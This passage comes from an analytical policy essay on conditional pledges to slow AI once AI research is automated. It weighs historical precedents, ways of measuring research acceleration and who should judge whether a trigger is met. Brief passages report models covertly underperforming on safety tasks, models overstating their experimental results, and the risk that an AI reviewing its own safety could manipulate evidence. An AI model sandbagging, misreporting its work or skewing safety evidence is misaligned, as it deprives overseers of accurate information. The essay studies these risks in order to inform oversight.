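The escalator clause was quite well drafted. It let the signatories loosen the rules together and still have a ceiling, rather than keep a limit that Japan ignored or give up limits altogether. But the treaty did nothing to restrain Japan, and the new ceiling of 45,000 tons was far below what Japan was building. War broke out the following year, so it's hard to know how long the signatories would have kept to the new limit.

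Current AI policies allow companies to loosen their safeguards in response to rivals, but they generally don't set a second limit to fall back on. A pledge could set one. For example, developers that had agreed to keep new models out of AI research for 90 days could agree in advance to drop to 45 days, not zero, if an outside developer refused to join.

### The nuclear test moratorium

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, but kept the right to resume if the US and Britain kept testing, which they did. In August, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once talks on a test ban began on 31 October, provided the Soviet Union did not test either. He would extend the suspension a year at a time if the talks made progress. Britain made a similar offer.

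The Soviet Union then tested on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had started. Eisenhower said this released the US from its promise, but that it would still hold off testing for the time being. None of the three countries then carried out a known nuclear test for almost 34 months. No treaty required this, and each government judged for itself whether the others were complying.

Eisenhower used his discretion to continue the US pledge after the first breach. A strictly reciprocal pledge would have collapsed within days. Discretion usually weakens a pledge, because it lets the party making it find excuses, but in this case it helped the pledge last.

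The arrangement weakened over time. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the formal American commitment expire but promised to give notice before any new test. The Soviet Union said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. American scientists also carried out experiments that released almost no nuclear energy, and they did not count these as tests.

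On 30 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing French tests and international tension among its reasons. It set off the first bomb two days later and more than 50 others that autumn, including the largest in history. It must have been preparing for months. The US resumed underground tests within about two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until the following April.

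The nuclear test moratorium is encouraging for a pledge to slow AI because two hostile superpowers stopped testing for nearly three years on the strength of separate public statements. But it ended abruptly, and the side that had prepared to resume testing gained a lot by moving first. Its seven-month lead did not decide the arms race, because both countries already had enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other. A lead of that length might matter much more with automated research. The moratorium may also have helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground, though fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably helped too.

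### What the cases have in common

The table leaves out Anthropic's November delay because it did not follow from a published promise. It treats the ASL-3 safeguards separately from the promise to pause.

| Promise | Who judged the condition | Cost of keeping it | Exit | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic | Reasonable, by its own account | Board could change the policy | Anthropic activated them in 2025 |
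| Anthropic: pause if safeguards lagged | Anthropic | Very high at the upper levels | Board could change the policy | Anthropic withdrew it before declaring the condition met |
| EU: 30% emissions cut | The EU and its member states | Moderate, and lower after the recession | None needed unless the EU accepted that others had done enough | The EU stayed at 20% |
| London Naval Treaty: size limits | A fixed date for guns, each signatory for tonnage | Higher once Japan built larger ships | Allowed, with notice and consultation for tonnage | The signatories raised both limits |
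| Nuclear test moratorium | Each government | Higher as the weapons race and the Berlin crisis went on | Free, apart from the promises each side made | It lasted almost 34 months |

How much a company must give up to keep a promise seems to matter most, and the two Anthropic promises are the best evidence for this. Both involved the same company, policy and judge, and Anthropic kept the one that required less sacrifice. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the other promise was also much vaguer and may have been impossible to carry out.

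These cases are less useful for deciding who should judge whether a condition has been met. The promisors judged nearly all of the conditions themselves. The exception was the gun clause, which left very little to argue about because it depended on whether certain countries had agreed to something by a certain date. None of the cases had an independent adjudicator, so they don't show how much one would help.

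All the parties could also withdraw without breaking a binding rule, so the cases are poor evidence about pledges with real penalties. They do suggest that how a party withdraws matters. The naval signatories had to consult one another first, and they agreed on a new limit. The Soviet Union gave two days' notice, and the US then had to catch up.

These five promises don't give a reliable success rate, because the sample is small and the count depends on how success is defined. Perhaps one, Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, succeeded if success means making the promised sacrifice when the time came, but at least four did if it means not breaking the promise's terms. Even with an agreed definition and five cases picked at random, two successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

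These cases are also a biased sample. All are famous or recent, and in each the condition came close enough to being met to cause an argument. Promises whose conditions never came close, or that people kept without any fuss, are easy to forget. A useful estimate would have to start from a list of conditional promises compiled by someone who didn't know how they ended.

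## Whether automated AI research can be measured

A trigger for automated AI research is much harder to check than the gun clause in the 1936 naval treaty. In autumn 2026, most tests of AI systems working alone suggested that full automation was still some way off, but the most thorough study of Anthropic's overall progress put the company very close to its threshold. Both can be right, because AI can make researchers much faster long before it can replace them.

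### How three companies define the trigger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define automated research in two ways, by what AI could do and by how much it speeds up AI progress.

| Policy | What AI could do | How fast AI progresses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
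| OpenAI, April 2025 (higher level) | Work as a research scientist at a superhuman level | A new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Substantially faster than in the past, because of AI |

Anthropic meets its threshold for speed if it expects automation to double the pace of progress. A tripling would far exceed that but still fall short of OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI's test also requires the faster pace to last for months, so nobody could confirm that OpenAI had met it until months after the change began.

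Under Anthropic's policy, meeting either definition is enough. A single task that AI can't do could keep the first from being met. For example, if AI wrote all the code and ran all the experiments but people still had to choose the research directions, Anthropic could not replace its whole research staff, even if it needed only a tenth of them. According to Zinner, the company did not think in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 was close to meeting this definition.

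The second definition has three conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The baseline is the faster of two rates: the one it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
2. It is plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity.
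3. If the trend continues, progress is likely to accelerate even more.

Anthropic revised this definition in July to settle how it applies when AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but automated researchers restore it. AI is then responsible for half of all progress, yet the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because gains from AI might keep only offsetting the slowdown. That is reasonable if the shortage is permanent, but if it ended, progress could double very quickly at a company that had not yet crossed the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

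### Why doubling researchers' output is not enough

Anthropic explains a doubled rate of progress with the example of a developer that each year triples both the computing power it uses to train its models and the efficiency of its algorithms. Together these improve its models as much as a 9-fold increase in computing power would, which Anthropic calls a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so the developer would need an 81-fold (9 × 9) effective scaleup in a year, not an 18-fold one.

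Computing power depends on money and construction, so suppose it still only triples. Better algorithms then have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which used to take three years (3 × 3 × 3). Algorithms therefore have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed.

Tripling the progress in algorithms takes much more than three times the research labour, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Progress in algorithms then speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour. Applied to Anthropic's example, the model gives these results:

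| Researchers' output | Pace of progress in algorithms | Effective scale-up in a year | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 9 times | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.4 | 14 times | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 2 | 27 times | 1.5 |
| 9 times | 3 | 81 times | 2 |

A company whose researchers got twice as much done would therefore progress only about 20% faster. Even the last row may be too optimistic, because a company that works faster also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the required speed-up might by now be about 10 times, though she calls this very uncertain. She means each researcher doing everything ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because they would get in each other's way.

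Other estimates of the researcher speed-up needed to double overall progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses 5-fold, and puts the AI Futures Project's figure at around 8. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, was disputing Anthropic's statement that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was then observing, or about 40-fold. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff now informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. That would be more than enough on three of the four estimates, but less than a third of what is needed on Anthropic's. Anyone drafting a pledge triggered by researchers' output would first have to choose between these estimates.

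### What AI can do alone

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI can do without help. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach three working months, or about 500 hours, in early 2028.

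No particular task length corresponds to automated research. Many research projects take months, but a company might automate them by dividing them into day-long tasks. If a model succeeds half the time, a person or another model also has to pick out the successes. That is easy when a computer can check the answer, but hard when the answer is a judgement about which line of research to drop.

These tests are also becoming more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the tasks would have to become ten times as long each year to stay equally difficult for the best models, which would raise the cost further.

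Tests of particular research skills give very uneven results. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Mythos Preview's result is superhuman, but Anthropic sets the goal and the measure of success, and choosing goals is a large part of research.

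Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, set a harder problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

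This is good evidence that those models could not replace Anthropic's or OpenAI's best researchers, but much weaker evidence about how much they could speed up research. If most progress comes from many small improvements, as Favaro and Clark argue, a model could fail to invent anything important and still greatly accelerate the people it works with. The test also quickly becomes unreliable, because descriptions of the human method end up in newer models' training data. Epoch AI tried two such models, and they did better without fully solving the task. Nobody can tell how much of that improvement came from research ability and how much from memory. To repeat the test fairly, Epoch AI would need a new discovery that is absent from the newest models' training data.

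Open-ended research has no obvious score. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers had not yet been published, and had the researchers behind the original work judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Expert judgement can catch a plausible but worthless study that an automatic check would miss. But two questions are a very small sample. An agent that could satisfy the experts half the time would still fail both questions one time in four. Experts who have already answered a question may also be harsh on a different approach.

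Anthropic got a much better result when success was easier to score. It had Claude agents work on how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

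Anthropic has also tried to test judgement directly. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a mistake, and showed models only the work up to that point. A separate model, which could see how the work turned out, judged whose next step was better. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Since Anthropic picked moments when people had made mistakes, these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise is more informative, because both models were given the same kind of test.

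Testing models on ordinary office work is another useful check. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Epoch AI studies AI but doesn't build models, so the result is limited evidence about how fast a developer can go, but it is another reason to doubt that the models could replace a whole research staff.

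### Asking staff and counting code

Companies can also measure how much AI helps the people who use it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The report that includes this poll also contains the code figures that Giansiracusa played down: Claude wrote more than 80% of the code in May, and the amount merged per engineer was 8 times as high.

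Anthropic warns that the true gain in output was probably lower than 4 times and almost certainly lower than 8. Redwood Research guesses that even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers become less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value. Anthropic's figures also include extra work that could be worth much more or much less than its volume suggests. In April, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years, and without AI probably nobody would have done it.

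The share of work AI does is hard to interpret. A reply on Redwood Research's blog calls it relatively useless as a measure, because having AI changes which work a company does. The share also stops being informative as it nears 100%. If AI already writes 80% of a company's code, that share can rise by only a quarter, even if the models become ten times as capable.

The share of research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues. This measure has more room to grow than the share of code written by AI, and it seems closer to what a trigger is meant to measure. But a company could raise or lower it by changing what counts as a piece of work or as high-level supervision.

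Staff surveys depend on people's ability to imagine working without AI. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks 16 experienced programmers could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. AI has improved greatly since then, so the result doesn't show how much it helps today, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. In May, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, framing and coarse questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February Risk Report. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

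Even a perfectly accurate survey of staff output would not measure how much overall progress had sped up. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post by a researcher who follows the companies closely, estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Experiments, computing power and research ideas had not sped up nearly as much as the engineering.

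### The overall pace of progress

The most direct test of Anthropic's second definition is to measure whether its models are improving twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks that METR staff spent working at the company, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

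METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

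The threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval. Better data might narrow it, but several other choices matter as much as the amount of data:

- **Which models count.** Including models from all developers lowers METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.
- **When the faster trend began.** *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic's own calculations from earlier in the year. If the change came with Claude Opus 4.5, progress had become 1.86 times as fast. If it came with the next model, Opus 4.6, the figure was 4.28.
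- **Whether there was a jump or a change of slope.** dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with a one-off jump when the larger Mythos models appeared. The data still fitted quite well, with progress afterwards 1.63 times as fast as before.

METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost nothing has changed, to 2.9, which would put Anthropic far past its threshold.

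The deeper difficulty may be the scale. Saying that progress has doubled requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no such scale exists for AI. Suppose four successive models answer 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% of the questions on a test correctly. The gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 and then 7, so progress seems to be slowing. But the odds of a correct answer, which are also a valid measure, rise by a factor of about 2.7 each time, so progress is steady on that scale.

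Anthropic's definition avoids some of this by measuring progress in years at the earlier rate. The company still has to decide how much another year at that rate would have achieved, which depends on extending the old trend along some scale. Lewis's objection is therefore a good reason to distrust small differences, such as between 1.9 and 2.1, but it matters less when many different measures all show a large change.

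The measures also cover some kinds of work much better than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and companies have focused on improving their models. Progress may have sped up less elsewhere. This bias partly suits the trigger, because building AI involves a lot of programming. But the measures would tend to miss slow progress in research judgement, which could hold back the rest of AI research.

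### Four reasons the evidence may stay unclear

**Automation is gradual.** AI took over research at Anthropic piece by piece, not on any single day in 2026, and the overall pace rose through 1.5 and 1.8 towards 2. Chan and colleagues, who want governments to watch for the start of an intelligence explosion, say that defining one precisely still requires future research. Zinner compares three versions of a paragraph in Anthropic's share prospectus, which show how hard the change is to see from inside the company. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. Eight days after that, it announced that it had met the threshold, relying on expectations about future models.

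Relying on expectations avoids some of the delay but makes the finding harder to check. Outsiders can dispute a benchmark trend once they have the data, but a forecast also depends on models that only the company has seen. Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

**Causes are hard to separate.** METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, but called this substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

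A trigger based only on speed might have been set off by a speedup in early 2024, when AI was doing very little AI research. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That is a factor of 1.9, exactly METR's estimate for Anthropic. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Anthropic's second condition is meant to prevent other causes from being mistaken for automation, but "plausible" is a weak standard, and a new training technique could arrive at the same time as real automation.

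A developer could test more directly whether AI is speeding up research by withholding its best models from randomly chosen projects and comparing their progress with that of the other projects. This would show how much AI helps a project, but not how much the whole company gains when every project feeds into the same model. It would also slow the chosen projects, which a company in a race would be reluctant to accept.

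**Companies may avoid measuring.** A developer whose pledge depends on a number has a reason not to collect it, or to publish the most favorable version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, its central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a true figure above 2 "plausible", though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public version was therefore defensible. But METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and "roughly 2" would have informed readers better.

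METR had more access than any previous outside group, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is real, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would also help anyone who wanted to copy it, but the redactions leave the public with a conclusion it can't check. Anthropic has published more about its own automation than the law requires. Chan and colleagues describe the companies' voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven, and note that existing laws either don't properly cover internal AI research or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest requiring companies to report standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and how they divide their research spending between people, experiments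 and running AI. This would make it harder for companies to drop an indicator once it became inconvenient.

**Models may underperform.** A model can also perform below its ability on a test without disclosing that it did so, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

These problems mostly make automation look less advanced than it is or delay its detection. The main exception is confusing automation with some other cause. Failing to find automated research is therefore weaker evidence than finding it, especially when the company that looked would have to slow down if it found any.

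### One threshold, several indicators or a fixed wait

A single threshold is easy to understand and hard to quietly reinterpret. It works well when the measurement error is much smaller than the distance to the threshold. By November 2026 this was no longer true at Anthropic. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration, but most of the METR and Anthropic researchers who worked on the question leaned towards thinking it had not been crossed in July. They disagreed about whether the measure of acceleration was slightly above or below the threshold of 2, when its true value could easily have been 1.5 or 2.8.

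A pledge could use several indicators instead. The thresholds in this table are invented, but each might have seemed reasonable to someone writing a pledge a year or two earlier.

| Indicator | Invented threshold | Reading in 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of task completed half the time | 160 hours | Up to 27 hours | No |
| Gain from inventing a training method | 50% of the human gain | 15% at best | No |
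| Research work done with only high-level supervision | 50% | 26% | No |
| Code written by AI | 75% | More than 80% | Yes |
| Staff's estimate of their own speed-up | 10 times | About 12 times | Yes |
| Overall pace of progress | 2 times | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Too close to tell |

The rule for combining the indicators matters as much as the indicators themselves. This pledge would have taken effect by May, when AI passed the threshold for code, if any one of the six indicators were enough, but not if four were required. A company that chose the rule after seeing the readings could therefore decide whether its pledge took effect.

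Combining indicators reduces error only if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each of three indicators has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 10% of the time. If all three come from the same company's data and share the same flaw, the chance stays at 20%. A good set would therefore mix sources, such as an outside test of AI working alone, the company's records of its AI use, and outsiders' estimates of the overall pace of progress.

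A pledge should also use both kinds of question in the table, but without averaging them, which would hide the answer to each. The first three rows are mostly about whether AI can do research without people, and the last two are about how fast people and AI progress together. A pledge meant to preserve human oversight should give more weight to the first kind, because the danger is that people will stop understanding the work. A pledge meant to stop capabilities from advancing faster than society can adapt should give more weight to the second, because it makes little difference to society whether people still choose the experiments.

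Other triggers do not require anyone to determine whether AI research has been automated. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose stopping any training run above a set amount of computing power. They prefer this to capability tests because tests cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought to look for, while computing power can be calculated in advance. They accept that better algorithms would soon make any fixed limit outdated, so experts would lower it whenever a model matched earlier performance with less computing power.

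Automated research would strain this arrangement, as it would strain the treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed. If the pace doubled in Anthropic's example, experts would have to cut the limit to a twenty-seventh each year, instead of a third, to keep the same models out of reach. They would also need capability tests to work out the size of the cut, and those tests would raise many of the same measurement problems.

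A fixed waiting period requires much less information. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, people can still disagree about which models advance the frontier, but they don't have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of chips and staff, or estimate what researchers would have achieved without AI. The drawback is that the wait is the same length whether automation is harmless or nearly out of control.

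A developer could combine a waiting period with measurement by adopting a wait that applies to every frontier model and grows with the estimated pace of progress. For example, the wait could be 60 days multiplied by the amount by which the pace exceeds 1. At a pace of 1.9 the developer would wait 54 days, and at 2.1 it would wait 66. People who disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold would then be arguing over 12 days rather than over whether the pledge applied at all. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would still allow waits of anywhere from 30 to 108 days, and the developer would have reason to argue for the low end. Because most of the evidence is confidential, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the developer was right.

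## Who decides that the trigger has been met

Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Anthropic itself decides whether its own threshold has been met, but it writes in its policy that third parties should probably determine which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

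When the evidence is unclear, as it was in autumn 2026, whether a company must slow down depends on who decides if the trigger has been met and on what the pledge requires when nobody can tell. Who decides would hardly matter if AI had plainly taken over all research at the company.

### Six possible adjudicators

| Adjudicator | Evidence it can see | Interest in the answer | Speed | Does its ruling bind? |
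|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Everything | Very large, since a finding could cost it its lead | Days | Only while the company keeps the policy |
| Its board or a trust | What executives pass on, plus what it asks for | Smaller, if members own no shares | Days to weeks | Yes, inside the company |
| An outside evaluator | What the company agrees to show | Small, but it needs the company to invite it back | Two to four months so far | No, unless the pledge makes it binding |
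| A government agency | Whatever the law lets it demand | Political, including fear of losing to China | Months, or days with emergency powers | Yes, unless a court overturns it |
| An expert panel | What the parties submit | Depends on who picks the members | Weeks, if the members are already in place | Yes, if a contract or law provides for it |
| A treaty body | What member states let it inspect | Each member's national interest | Often years | On paper, but states have to enforce it |

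The company has the best evidence about whether the trigger has been met, and also the strongest reason to misread it. Giving the decision to someone more independent of the company reduces that conflict of interest, but it also makes the decision slower and more dependent on what the company chooses to disclose.

Formal authority may not be enough either. OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A board that ordered a long slowdown could face a similar revolt, particularly if employees owned shares.

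Treaty bodies can be very slow to rule on violations. Iran's secret nuclear sites became public in August 2002, but the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency did not formally find Iran in breach of its obligations until September 2005. At the current rate of AI progress, a finding that took three years would come too late to be useful as a trigger, although a treaty body could still set the rules that a faster adjudicator applies.

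### How Anthropic has judged its own models

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two research thresholds then in force, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. It said that ruling out this ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. Its models had already passed most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

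METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains what was wrong with that survey. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold.

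Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the question, but Anthropic at first counted that person as a no. METR saw no sign that the follow-ups put strong pressure on anyone. However, because Anthropic contacted only the people with worrying answers, it could catch answers that were mistakenly high but not ones that were mistakenly low.

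METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. It agreed because of its own tests and because customers had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. An adjudicator would not have evidence from customer use for an unreleased model, which may already be helping to build its successor.

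Anthropic found a sensible way around part of the problem. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every clearly more capable model, without first settling whether each one had crossed the threshold. This works well when the obligation is a report, but a company is much less likely to begin a long slowdown to avoid an argument about whether it has to.

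The later findings were also hard to reconcile. Early in November Anthropic told investors, in a statement that Cotra quotes, that it "may imminently meet" the current threshold. METR thought the company's July models might already have crossed it, and Cotra argued that the company had. By 10 November Anthropic had judged that its newest model was below the threshold, but it had also told investors, in the amended prospectus that Zinner quotes, that the company had met the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, only its own judgements had any effect.

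The company made its announcement in a share prospectus, which may matter because US law makes companies liable to investors for important omissions there. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason not to understate how far automation had gone. It had less reason to avoid doing so in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, which put the speed-up below the threshold. The two documents were three months apart, so the change might simply reflect new evidence. But a pledge could use the legal incentive by requiring the company to state its finding in a document that carries penalties for misleading readers.

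The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model can read far more internal evidence than a panel of people, and much faster. But it would be judging the safety of systems like itself, and Anthropic warns in its recommendations that AI systems this capable might manipulate the evidence.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only after Anthropic has concluded that a model is past the threshold. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that its models are below the threshold, the policy doesn't require the review that might correct the mistake. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request one, but Mowshowitz notes in the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic invited METR to review parts of the report anyway.

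### What METR could see and publish

METR has examined Anthropic's models and risk reports under several arrangements this year. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, METR (2026) relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
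| 8 May | Automated research, February Risk Report | An unpublished supplement and answers to questions | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
| 1 September | Research ability of Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of testing | Could edit the summary |
| 20 October | Misalignment, August Risk Report | The internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, and did neither |
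| 5 November | Pace of research, and automated research in the August Risk Report | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |

METR reported no redactions in May or October, when it had seen relatively little. In November, when it had seen much more, the public got the conclusion without most of the evidence, although METR could disclose where redactions affected its findings. According to Brinsa, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

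The October review was the most critical. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its July models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because its safeguards or training could be trusted. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

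METR therefore reached a similar verdict in May and October, finding that the company's conclusion was probably right but that the company had not shown it. A pledge has to specify what follows from such a verdict. The company could continue under a pledge that requires a slowdown only if someone proves danger, but it would have to slow down under one that requires it to prove safety first.

METR's reviews have also been too slow to start a short waiting period. Its finding about the models Anthropic had on 15 July came 113 days later, so a 90-day wait starting on 15 July would already have ended. Anthropic asks for outside reviews within 30 days, but METR published the May review nine weeks after receiving the supporting material. By then, Anthropic already had a more capable model, Mythos Preview.

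METR is more independent than most auditors. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic could decline individual requests for information, and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. If METR's findings could force a slowdown, Anthropic would have a much stronger reason to decline requests. A pledge that makes an evaluator's ruling binding should therefore also guarantee the evaluator's access, or treat a refusal as evidence that the trigger has been met.

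### OpenAI, Microsoft and the expert panel

OpenAI and Microsoft once agreed to let an expert panel decide a very similar question. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built AGI.

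This gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early, because a declaration would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable models. The definition was vague enough to make an early declaration a credible threat. The press later reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test for AGI, which required technology capable of earning investors about $100 billion in profits. A profit figure is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but it measures commercial success more than what AI can do.

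In October 2025 the companies changed the arrangement. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the panel:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
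- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models built after AGI.

The companies publicly agreed to have a panel decide whether the trigger had been met, but they did not announce who would choose its members, what standard of proof it would use or how long it would have to decide. This left unsettled most of what the two sides would dispute.

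The panel soon lost its main job. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI's revenue payments would run until 2030, up to a maximum total, regardless of its technological progress. They had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. But two companies with excellent lawyers and billions of dollars at stake evidently preferred not to rely on an expert panel to decide whether AGI had arrived.

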